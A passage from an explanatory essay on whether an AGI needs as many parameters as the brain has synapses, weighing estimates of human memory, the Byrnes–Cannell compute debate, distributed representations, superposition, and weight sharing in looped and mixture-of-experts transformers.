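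Some synapses also duplicate others. The hand-traced neuron in the human surgical sample made about 1.6 synapses with each cell it reached, and if the synapses onto the same cell act together, they count as one parameter. Other synapses may be innate, supporting learning without recording anything themselves. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guesses that leaving out innate synapses would lower the count by less than a factor of two. He also describes a model in which a dendrite responds only when about ten neighbouring synapses are active together. Those ten would behave like a single connection, although nobody knows how much of the cortex works this way.

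### How much has a person learned?

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to answer this question using memory experiments. In these experiments, people read text or look at pictures and later take a test, and their scores are compared with those of people who never saw the material. Landauer's results suggested that people store information in long-term memory at about two bits per second or less. Two bits per second for 16 hours a day over 70 years comes to about three billion bits. After allowing for forgetting and checking the result against other methods, he settled on roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

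Landauer knew this was tiny compared with the brain's hardware. He speculated that the surplus lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively.

In 2019, Mollica and Piantadosi made a narrower estimate of how much information an English speaker has to learn to know the language. They added up the information in the sounds, the spoken forms of about 40,000 words, the meanings and frequencies of those words, and the grammar. Their best guess was 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings made up 12 million of those bits, at around 300 per word, while grammar took fewer than a thousand. The total includes knowing what words like "volcano" mean but excludes facts about the world, such as which volcano destroyed Pompeii.

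Both estimates omit a lot. Landauer measured what people could show on a memory test, which misses most of what it takes to recognise a face, ride a bicycle or judge whether an argument is sound. His estimate of a billion bits is therefore probably too low for everything a brain has learned.

Byrnes tried to cover the whole cortex, using a language model as his measuring stick. His argument has four steps:

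1. At least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information that a 2022 language model also has, such as vocabulary, grammar, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. He bases this on brain scans and on what people lose when particular areas are damaged.
2. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Byrnes guesses that less precise parameters and other methods could shrink it to 100 gigabytes with little loss of performance.
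3. He guesses that this compressed model would still know 100 times more of such things than any person does. A person's share is then about one gigabyte, or roughly 10 billion bits.
4. If that gigabyte fills a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

Byrnes checks the result against a rate of learning. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate ten gigabytes, which he thinks is too much, if anything. That rate is about 50 times Landauer's. Byrnes also argues that vision, hearing and movement need not take up far more space, because separate AI models already do each of these jobs at least decently, and he believes each model would compress to less than a gigabyte.

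The estimate depends most on the third step, which has the least support. If GPT-3 stored only ten times as much knowledge as a person, the estimate would be 100 gigabytes, and if it stored the same amount, a terabyte. A commenter on the post objected that the reasoning is essentially circular, because it relies on the assumption that a 2022 model already stores everything human-level language requires. Compressed size also measures a model's capacity, which may not all be filled with knowledge.

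In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after another commenter reminded him of people with exceptional memories, especially Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their text might compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek had also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, and might have remembered what the pages looked like.

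Peek's case is weaker evidence against the original figure than the revision suggests. At a million letters per book, 9,000 books would contain only about 5 gigabytes even if the letters were completely random. To exceed 10 gigabytes with books alone, Peek would have had to store something like images of the pages. The higher figure does leave more room for everything else he knew, and for errors in the four steps.

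### The size of the gap

At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes. That is roughly 6,000 times Byrnes's first estimate of what they actually hold and 600 times his second.

| Estimate | Total | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, from synapse sizes (Bartol and colleagues) | 59 terabytes | 4.7 |
| Capacity, from Gardner's limit | 25 terabytes | 2 |
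| Stored information, Byrnes in 2024 | up to 100 gigabytes | 0.008 |
| Stored information, Byrnes in 2023 | up to 10 gigabytes | 0.0008 |
| Stored information, Landauer | 125 megabytes | 0.00001 |
| Language alone, Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.5 megabytes | 0.0000001 |

Using Gardner's limit instead narrows the gap to a factor of between 250 and 2,500. Assuming one bit per synapse, as the mouse cortex suggests, would halve the gap again, and assuming 300 trillion synapses would triple it, but no reasonable choice among these figures closes it.

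Duplicate and innate synapses explain a small part of the gap. Some pairs of cells share several synapses, and correcting for this divides the gap by 1.6. Correcting for innate wiring removes at most another factor of two, which leaves a gap of around 200 to 2,000 times. If synapses also worked in clusters of ten, the gap would fall to between 20 and 200 times. Byrnes suspects that neighbouring groups of neurons also repeat much of one another's work, which might remove another factor of ten, but he says he is unsure of the details.

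He also suggests that the brain needs many copies of the same information. A computer's memory is separate from its processor, so the processor can use one stored number in a thousand calculations. A synapse both stores a strength and applies it, so information used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The clearest example is the visual cortex, which has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the visual field. The remaining synapses may also be spare capacity that helps a person learn from little data, in which case an AGI that learned from equally little data might need it too.

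One of the lower estimates, Byrnes's hundred gigabytes, is 800 billion bits, so a network that stored just one bit in each parameter could hold everything a person has learned in 800 billion parameters. If that estimate is right, a network the size of today's largest open models would be big enough, though it would be practical only if one that compact can think at a useful speed.

### Would a compact memory need more computation?

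Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, disputes the second condition. He accepts that the brain probably holds much less than 10^14 bytes of information, but argues that this is unrelated to how large an efficient circuit must be. In his view, circuits that are fast and use little energy are never also compact.

One of Cannell's examples is a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene in its weights. The network is very small, but it has to use every weight to work out the colour of a single point. A program could store the same scene as a large table or tree of points, which would take far more memory but let it find any point in a few steps. Cannell thinks that the brain's language areas and a language model compute much the same thing in these two ways. The brain has a large, sparse network in which only a few connections are active at once, while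 the model has a small, dense one and uses all of it for every token. Storing the brain's knowledge in fewer connections would therefore save memory but require more operations.

Cannell also rejected the third step of Byrnes's estimate. People are more capable than GPT-3, so he found it implausible that they store only a hundredth as much about language. He also thought a single graphics card would be far too slow for a network the size of the brain. By his estimate, such a network has to read about 10^14 bytes from memory every second, and the card Byrnes had in mind reads 10^12, so the network would need a hundred cards. Byrnes's 10 gigabytes, by contrast, would fit on one card, which could read all of it a hundred times a second.

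Byrnes answered by counting operations. If the brain's extra synapses save computation, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3 for a similar amount of thinking. He puts the cortex at 10^14 operations per second, assigns a tenth of that to language and abstract concepts, and assumes that one thought takes 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^12 operations per thought. For GPT-3, he counts one pass forward through the network and one pass back, or about 3 × 10^11 operations. By his estimate, then, the brain uses ten times as many operations as GPT-3.

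Cannell redid the calculation with different inputs. He considered 10^13 operations per second plausible for the brain, which gives 3 × 10^11 operations per thought. He estimated about 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3's two passes and concluded that the two figures were equal within the uncertainty. He added that the brain uses far less energy and learned its language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. Byrnes considers the energy unimportant, since even a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost only about two dollars an hour. He thinks people's greater capability comes from working out how to do things they have never done, which need not take more stored information.

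Byrnes also doubts that the brain and a language model do the same computation. Cannell cites experiments in which activity inside language models predicts activity in the brain's language areas. Byrnes replies by imagining that the visual cortex shared its weights across the image, but scientists had only invented networks without weight sharing. They would still find similar features at similar stages in the cortex and in their networks, and might wrongly conclude that the two were the same kind of network.

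Byrnes has the stronger argument on the number of operations. The brain's language areas have roughly 60 to 140 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, but even on Cannell's numbers they reduce the number of operations by less than a factor of three. However, this comparison equates one pass through GPT-3 with a human thought, and GPT-3 was well short of human ability. If a small model has to produce thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person reaches in a few seconds, the brain's large network could be using much less computation.

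Cannell's general rule is too strong, because some networks are compact without needing more operations. A shared image filter, for instance, saves weights without adding any multiplications. But mixture-of-experts models show that the trade-off he describes is real, since they use extra parameters to reduce the computation for each token. Which pattern applies probably depends on what the network has to store. A procedure used everywhere can be compact and need little computation, while a large collection of rarely used facts takes less computation to search when it is spread out. Even where Cannell is right, his argument doesn't rule out an AGI with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, but it suggests that such a system could be slow or expensive to run.

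## How do distributed representations reuse weights across concepts?

A distributed representation encodes each concept as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This allows a network to use one weight for many concepts. A local representation instead gives every concept its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called the local scheme the most straightforward because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of its knowledge. A distributed representation can reduce the number of units without reducing the number of connections, which is what a synapse count measures.

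### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Together the trees contained 104 facts about 12 relationships, such as who Colin's aunts are. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to turn on the output unit for the person who completed the fact.

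The input layer had one unit for each of the 24 people and 12 relationships, so nothing in the input showed that two people were alike. The person units fed a group of six units, too few to give each person a separate one, and the relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a middle layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and an output layer with one unit per person. The connections between these layers had 576 weights in total.

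After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton examined the weights leading into those six units. One unit distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these categories. None of the six units encoded sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer.

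Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, and tested each version on the four facts he had left out. One version got all four right and the other got three. Eight answers is a small sample, but random guesses among 24 people would rarely be right. Learning which people tend to appear together would not have helped either, because no correct answer in the test had been an answer for the same person in training.

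The network answered correctly because people who share features also share weights. Suppose the training facts leave out the father of Emilio, an Italian in the middle generation. Training on facts about other people has already adjusted the weights so that the father of someone in the middle generation is in the oldest generation, and the father of an Italian is Italian. Hinton calls such rules micro-inferences. Combined with the branch of the family and the sex of a father, these rules leave Roberto as the only possible answer. A drawback of sharing weights was that the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family on every test question.

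The distributed network did not save any weights, though. A lookup network with one hidden unit per fact would need only three connections for each, from the person, from the relationship and to the answer, or 312 in all. The distributed network could answer new questions, and it would also save weights if there were more to know about each person. It uses 12 weights per person, six in and six out, however many relationships it covers, while the lookup network needs three per fact. With about four facts per person, the two numbers are nearly equal. With a hundred, the lookup network would need 300 weights per person, while the distributed network would still need 12 if six features were enough to work out all the answers.

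### Counting patterns and regions

A common argument for distributed representations is that they can label far more concepts than local ones with the same number of units. In a local representation, n units can stand for n concepts. If each concept is a pattern of units that are on or off, n units can form 2^n patterns. Six units give 64 patterns, more than enough for Hinton's 24 people, and 40 units give about a trillion.

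But giving each concept its own pattern doesn't store any facts about it. Seven digits can give ten million telephones different numbers, but a directory of their owners still needs ten million entries. Other units must also be able to use the patterns. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) gives the example of a unit with two inputs that should turn on when they match and off when they differ. No choice of weights can make it do this. By Gardner's limit, a unit with 40 inputs can learn only about 80 arbitrary yes-or-no answers, even though its inputs can form a trillion patterns. Distributed patterns also make it harder to represent several things at once, because the patterns blend.

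A similar counting argument applies to depth. Many modern networks use a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. In 2014, Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio showed that the largest possible number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Each layer can fold the space of inputs like a sheet of paper, so one cut by a later layer goes through every folded part.

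For a single input number, their result guarantees that some network with five layers of four units has at least 1,280 regions. It has 93 parameters, including the thresholds. A network with one hidden layer would need 1,279 units and 3,838 parameters for as many regions. But 93 parameters cannot set the formulas in 1,280 regions independently. Most of the regions are copies of one another, which helps only if the task repeats in the same way. Trained networks also fall far short of the maximum. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick found that the typical number of regions depended on the total number of units rather than on depth, both before and during training.

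### How superposition works

A layer with m units can have at most m directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If each feature of the input, such as "is written in French", has its own perpendicular direction, then m features can vary without disturbing each other. In superposition, a layer represents more than m features by using directions that aren't all perpendicular.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in a network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, pointing towards the corners of a pentagon.

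Sparse features can share dimensions because they seldom get in each other's way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the simplest case, in which two on-off features share one number:

h = f₁ − f₂

A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature, and one applied to −h recovers the second. Both outputs are correct unless the two features are on together, in which case they cancel, h is zero, and both outputs are zero. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other would have an error of p. When each feature is on one percent of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of fifty. When each is on half the time, sharing has no advantage.

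Wide layers have room for many more features because, as Elhage and colleagues note, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so one active feature makes any other look about 1.6 percent active. With a hundred features active at once, this interference typically grows to about 16 percent.

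The width a layer needs depends far more on how many features are active together than on how many exist. Shi and colleagues review results showing that if a single linear map is to read out every feature, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but almost with the square of the number active at once. A decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the layer's activity can work with a width roughly proportional to the number active.

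Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, a trillion-parameter model might do the work of a much larger network, perhaps one closer to the brain in size. That depends on whether the simulated network has more connections than the real one or only more neurons.

### Superposition saves neurons, not connections

Storing features is easier than computing new ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the number of parameters needed to compute features in superposition. In one of their tasks, a network has a long list of outputs, each of which should turn on when two particular inputs are both on. A single network design must be able to produce the outputs in any order, and its parameters determine the order.

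The bound comes from counting the possible orders. A million outputs can be arranged in 1,000,000! ways, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. In general, d outputs require on the order of d log d bits of parameters, even if the network is allowed some mistakes. Since a square layer of width m has m² weights, a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision needs a width of at least about the square root of d log d. Merely representing d sparse features takes a width of about log d. Adler and Shavit constructed a network that comes close to their lower bound.

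A sparse network that gave each of the million outputs its own neuron would have a million neurons and two million connections. In a network that uses superposition, 18.5 million bits would fit into a single square layer about 1,100 neurons wide, with 1.2 million parameters of 16 bits each. If each parameter held only two bits, the network would need more than nine million. So superposition could reduce the number of neurons by nearly a factor of a thousand, but it would save few connections or none. The sparse network needs so few connections because the choice of which inputs to connect also stores information, as it may in the brain.

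This is a serious problem for the argument from reuse, which compares parameters with synapses. On tasks like this one, a brain with one sparsely connected neuron per feature might need no more synapses than a model that uses superposition needs parameters.

Regular tasks can require far fewer parameters, because the parameters do not have to specify an arbitrary list. In 2024 Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that detects every pair of active inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. To check a particular pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, when the inputs are in superposition, the required width grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, while the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. These results concern very large networks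 and may not apply well at practical sizes. In a version with separate inputs, the width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, and for a million inputs that power is already 25 billion.

Training does not always find such solutions. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network beat one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the task, and it vanished when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did get a network to share neurons across features on the corrected task, by penalising large errors more heavily than the usual squared error does. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The savings in such experiments are again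 mainly in neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a related task, allowed ample parameters and limited only the number of neurons.

### Superposition and scaling laws

Superposition may help explain why larger language models have lower losses. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models with up to 10,240 features. Models with weak superposition represented only the most common features, and the effect of width on their loss depended on how common the remaining features were. Models with strong superposition represented every feature, and their loss fell in inverse proportion to width over a wide range of feature frequencies. The researchers attribute this to geometry, because many directions packed into m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m.

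They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depended on size was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of one. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) adds that the toy model's loss falls inversely with width only above a critical width, where every feature has a direction. Below that width, some features have almost no representation and extra width does little to reduce the loss.

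Superposition may not shrink today's models further. If they are already in strong superposition, the scaling laws fitted to them already reflect any savings in parameters. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grows with width to the power 2.52, so doubling the width to halve the interference takes 5.7 times as many parameters. They think training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, but they did not test this in language models.

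The evidence is also narrow, because Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and examined only the matrix that turns a model's final activity into predictions. Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A wider model must also have fewer layers if its parameter count stays the same, because a transformer's size grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, as *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. Liu and colleagues expect the processing done in those layers to become a more important limit than width above 70 billion parameters.

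### Arbitrary facts have nothing to share

The facts in the family trees take few bits to store because they follow rules. Recording each of the 24 people's positions takes about 80 bits, since there are 24! ways to assign the names. The rules of kinship and the shape of the trees then determine all 104 facts. If each person's "aunt" or "nephew" were picked at random, no rule could predict the answers, so each would take 4.6 bits to choose from 24 people, or about 480 bits for all 104 facts. Adding a new relationship, such as great-aunt, would take one more rule in the family trees, but a separate answer for each new fact if the relationships were random.

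However a network represents concepts, it must store F × log2 V bits to learn F unrelated facts that each have V equally likely answers. If a parameter holds about two bits, as some experiments suggest, a trillion parameters could hold at most about 200 billion facts with a thousand possible answers each, and twice as many facts would take twice as many parameters.

Few real facts are completely arbitrary. A city in Peru is more likely than most to have a Spanish or Quechua name, so storing the name takes fewer bits once the country is known. A distributed representation can exploit such regularities, but it still has to store the details they don't predict.

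### The cortex uses distributed codes too

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from 237 neurons in two monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had to recognise or reproduce the sequence. Many neurons responded to combinations of picture, order and task, for example to a particular picture only when it came first and only in one version of the task. A linear readout of the population could therefore sort the 24 experimental conditions into groups in a very large number of ways. This flexibility declined when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that they were relying on it.

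The cortex also seems to share features in a way that supports generalisation, as Hinton's network did. In 2020, Bernardi and colleagues trained decoders to read task variables from neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. The decoders often worked in conditions they had not been trained on, so the neurons must have represented the same variable similarly across conditions.

Other neurons are much more selective. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues found cells in and around the human hippocampus that responded to many different pictures of one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and to few or none of the other pictures. Parts of the brain may therefore share less across concepts than a language model does. But brains also use distributed coding, so that alone is no reason to expect an AGI to be smaller than a brain.

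### Could a better learning algorithm make the difference?

The argument from distributed representations needs another premise, such as that artificial networks learn to use each connection better than brains do. Hinton suggested that they might in a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that the brain has 100 trillion connections and a large language model has a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so it might have a much better learning algorithm. That algorithm is backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how each weight contributed to it.

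Hinton had also used backpropagation to train the family-tree network, but he was much less optimistic about it then. In a talk from the same year, *Learning in Massively Parallel Nets*, he warned that such methods learned extremely slowly in networks with more than a few thousand connections. Later networks proved this worry wrong. He also doubted that the brain learns by backpropagation, and his more recent suggestion depends on that doubt being correct.

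Some learning rules store more than others. Hopfield's network adds each memory in a single step, and Hinton noted in 1989 that repeated training on the same patterns could increase its storage considerably. Gardner's limit allows an improvement of about 14 times. That would justify "far fewer" parameters, but a trillion-parameter model would need a factor of 100 to 300. The brain may also already do better than Hopfield's simple rule.

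The comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence for Hinton's premise, because GPT-4 may know more than a person simply because it was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read. Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that the brain uses a different learning principle from backpropagation. In their simulations, this principle learned more efficiently than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, including learning from few examples. Lillicrap, Hinton and others argued in 2020 that the cortex may instead approximate backpropagation. If so, the learning algorithm would give artificial networks much less of an advantage.

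## How many parameters does sharing weights save?

Weight sharing reduces the number of parameters directly, whereas distributed representations mostly save units. A network can share weights across positions in an image, or across steps of computation by running the same layers several times. In experiments so far, repeating layers has reduced the number of parameters needed by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 3.

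### One edge detector or hundreds of thousands

A convolutional network slides the same filters across the whole image, so it needs only one edge detector, while the visual cortex needs one for each part of the visual field. Synapses in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, change only in response to the signals that reach them, so what one small patch learns does not transfer to the next. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of these patches and thinks each one has to learn edge detection separately.

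Some behavioural evidence supports him. In 1991, Karni and Sagi trained people to spot a few oddly angled lines in one part of the visual field. People improved over several days but lost most of the improvement when the target moved. In 2008, Xiao and colleagues found that such skills can transfer to a second location if people also practise a different task there. They suggested that the transfer depends on later brain areas that are not tied to one part of the visual field, so their result does not imply that early visual cortex copies synapses.

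"Learn" may be slightly too strong. Wiesel and Hubel reported in 1974 that very young monkeys with no visual experience already had cells tuned to edges at particular angles. Genes and spontaneous neural activity evidently supply part of the pattern. But every patch still needs its own synapses to implement that pattern, so the synapse count stays the same.

Sharing weights could greatly shrink early visual cortex, but the saving across the whole brain is limited by how much of the brain does this kind of work. Byrnes puts the visual areas at 18 percent of the neocortex. If synapses are spread evenly, perfect sharing there could remove at most 18 percent of the cortex's 100 to 250 trillion synapses, or 18 to 45 trillion. That would reduce the total by a factor of at most about 1.2. A tenfold reduction would require sharing to eliminate 90 percent of all cortical synapses.

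Even 18 percent is a generous estimate, because it includes later visual areas, where many neurons respond to a face or an object across a large part of the visual field and sharing weights would save less. Areas for touch and hearing may also repeat some work from place to place, but Byrnes says he has no similarly simple account for most of the cortex.

Language models share weights across positions too, since they apply the same weights to every token in a passage. But a person hears or reads words one after another and processes each with the same synapses, so this sharing gives a language model little advantage over a brain. To gain one, the model would have to share weights in another way, and the main candidate is sharing them between layers.

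### How a looped transformer works

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers with two main parts each. Attention collects information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's state, a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights. A looped model runs some of its layers more than once, usually in three stages:

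1. The opening layers run once and turn each token into an initial state.
2. The repeated block updates the state and passes the result back to its own input, using the same weights every time. Before each pass, the model mixes in the output of the opening layers again.
3. The closing layers run once and turn the final state into a prediction of the next token.

The mixing in the second stage is essential in this design. When Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) removed it from a small looped model in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, the final loss rose from 2.8 to 7.4, meaning the model had barely learned anything. Some other designs have no separate opening and closing layers and repeat the whole stack.

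Looping saves memory but not computation. Running one block four times takes as many operations as running four different blocks once each, so a looped model can be small but slow.

In 2018, Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which applied the same block repeatedly instead of giving each layer its own weights. A year later, Lan and colleagues shared weights across all the layers of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and called the result ALBERT. A version with the same shape as the large BERT model had 18 million parameters instead of 334 million, but it scored lower. The version that beat the large BERT had much wider layers and 235 million parameters, only about 30% fewer, and ran about three times slower.

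### What looping gains at a fixed size

Recent looped models have done better. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both models run their whole stack of layers up to four times. The researchers report that on most benchmarks the models match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters, about three times as many. They found that looping did not increase the number of facts each parameter stores.

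The threefold figure needs some caution because the smaller Ouro model uses more computation than the 4-billion-parameter models it matches. With four loops, it performs roughly as many operations per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters. Other developers also trained the 4-billion-parameter models on different data, which could make the threefold figure too high or too low.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, controlled for this by comparing looped and ordinary models trained on the same data. Their design limits how much the state can grow from one loop to the next, because such growth had caused earlier looped models to fail during training. Jaggi (2026) reports in *Tying the Loop* that a Parcae model with 770 million parameters matched an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion, about 1.7 times as many.

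The best way to loop a model's layers depends on whether parameters or training computation are limited. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (October 2026) compared seven designs in models of 70 to 500 million parameters, with a few further tests at one billion. The designs included repeating the whole stack of layers, repeating only its middle third, repeating each layer several times before moving to the next, and repeating only the attention or feed-forward parts. For a given number of parameters, repeating the whole stack generally gave the best predictions. When training computation was limited, repeating only the middle third gave better predictions for the computation used.

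Ekbote and colleagues ran their 70- and 100-million-parameter models with up to 32 loops and found that the gains from extra loops shrank and eventually reversed, while some runs became unstable. Models trained on more text for their size benefited more consistently from additional loops. Because each loop requires more computation, they tested models with 200 to 500 million parameters only up to eight loops and those with a billion only up to four.

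Part of the problem seems to be that exact sharing forces later loops to repeat what earlier loops do. When Ekbote and colleagues gave each loop its own small adjustments to the shared weights, they hardly mattered with two loops but clearly helped with four or eight. In a 300-million-parameter model, the adjustments added 1.1 to 4.3 percent to the parameter count (excluding the parameters that represent the vocabulary). Doubling the number of separate layers added 51 percent, but the deeper model made better predictions for a similar amount of computation.

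### What one more loop is worth

A looped model can outperform an ordinary model of the same size but do worse than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation. Schwethelm and colleagues made the second comparison in their main experiment, where every model executed 20 layers for each token. The ordinary models had 20 separate layers. The looped models had two opening layers and two closing layers, and made up the remaining 16 by running eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times. At the same width, these looped models had about 61, 41 and 31 percent of the ordinary model's parameters, respectively, but needed almost the same number of operations.

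The researchers trained 116 models on six computing budgets, the largest of which was about 50 times the smallest. They then fitted all the results with a version of the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^a + B/D^b

Here N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. The sum in brackets is the effective parameter count, the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same data.

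The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps compared with adding separate blocks. It would be 1 if running a block four times were as good as having four separate blocks, and 0 if the extra runs added nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, four runs of a block are as good as about 1.9 separate blocks, and eight runs are as good as about 2.6.

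To see what this saves, take an ordinary model with 20 layers of 50 million parameters each, or one billion in total. The four-loop version stores only eight layers, which comes to about 410 million parameters with the weights that mix the input back in. Its effective size is

2 + (1.9 × 4) + 2 = 11.6 layers,

or 580 million parameters. But it still executes 20 layers, so it costs about as much to train as the billion-parameter model. Compared with an ordinary 580-million-parameter model trained on the same data, it has 1.4 times fewer parameters and needs 1.7 times as much computation. Eight loops raise the saving only to about 1.5 times, partly because that model repeats just two of its six stored layers.

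The estimate was stable within the range of the experiment. Separate fits to the smaller and larger budgets gave exponents of 0.44 and 0.49, and a fit to 240 runs with 18, 20 or 24 executed layers gave 0.47. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained an ordinary model and a four-loop model with about 20 times the largest budget in the fit. The looped model's loss was 0.061 higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 found at smaller budgets, so looping had not started to catch up with separate layers as the models grew.

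One result from Ekbote and colleagues appears to contradict this. Their two-loop models, trained on 80 tokens per parameter, reached a given quality with less computation than ordinary models trained on 160. But those ordinary models were small for the amount of text, so more text was probably helping them less and less. Adding a second loop was a better use of computation than adding text. Schwethelm and colleagues allowed the ordinary models to have more parameters, which was a better use of computation than adding a second loop.

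#### Can better designs raise the exponent?

The exponent depends on how developers build and train the model, and one common shortcut lowers it. Backpropagation normally traces the error back through every loop, but developers often save computation by tracing it only through the later ones. When Schwethelm and colleagues traced it through only the last half of the loops, the training computation per token fell by about 30 percent. They used the savings to train on more text, and the loss fell. But the exponent also fell, from 0.45 in a comparable set of runs to 0.38, because the early loops no longer received a direct training signal and each repetition contributed less. A looped model can therefore improve without making better use of its shared weights.

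Hyperconnections had the opposite effect, raising the exponent to 0.65. With these, the model keeps two parallel versions of its state between loops and learns separate weights for mixing them at each loop, which adds only 32 parameters at four loops. With the higher exponent, the eight stored layers in the example would be worth about 690 million parameters instead of 580 million. The exponent may be a little too high, because the ordinary models in the comparison did not have hyperconnections and might have benefited from them too.

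The loss on general text may also understate how much looping helps on particular tasks. When the researchers fitted the same formula to reading-comprehension questions, the exponent was 0.71, and for factual questions it was 0.58. Their results on mathematics and reasoning were too noisy to fit. For a model that repeats its whole stack four times, an exponent of 0.46 implies an effective size 1.9 times the real one, while 0.71 implies 2.7 times. The higher exponents on some tasks may help explain Ouro's larger saving.

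### Sharing only the experts

Layers can share only some of their weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters are in the experts, so sharing those alone can save a lot. Jaggi let groups of consecutive layers use the same experts, while each layer kept its own attention and router.

In the largest test, sharing experts across groups of four layers cut a model's parameters by about half, from 7.12 billion to 3.50 billion. Loss rose only from 2.820 to 2.825, and average accuracy on six benchmarks was nearly the same, at 47.5 and 47.4 percent. The smaller model used no more computation per token, since every token still passed through the same number of layers and experts. Sharing experts therefore appears to be a better way to save parameters than looping.

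Sharing worked less well in three smaller models with 459 to 523 million parameters, cutting their size by 43 to 52 percent but raising the loss by 0.05 to 0.07. Jaggi concludes that larger models lose less from sharing, but the difference may instead come from how much text the models were trained on. The small models trained on 10.5 billion tokens, or at least 20 per parameter, roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla. The large one trained on 15.7 billion, or about two per parameter, which may have been too little for its extra experts to help. If so, the gap between the two large models would widen with longer training. Finding out which explanation is right would require training both for much longer.

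Jaggi's experiments also suggest why sharing experts does little harm. In a separate 32-layer model, sharing the experts raised the loss by 0.037. Sharing the attention weights as well raised it by another 0.043, even though they make up far fewer of the parameters. Sharing the routing component too made no measurable difference. Attention gives each layer a different mixture of information from other tokens, so the same experts can do different work at different depths. Hyperconnections and the small adjustments that Ekbote and colleagues tested also let the repeated steps differ. Weight sharing seems to work best when a few unshared parameters keep the repeated steps from being identical.

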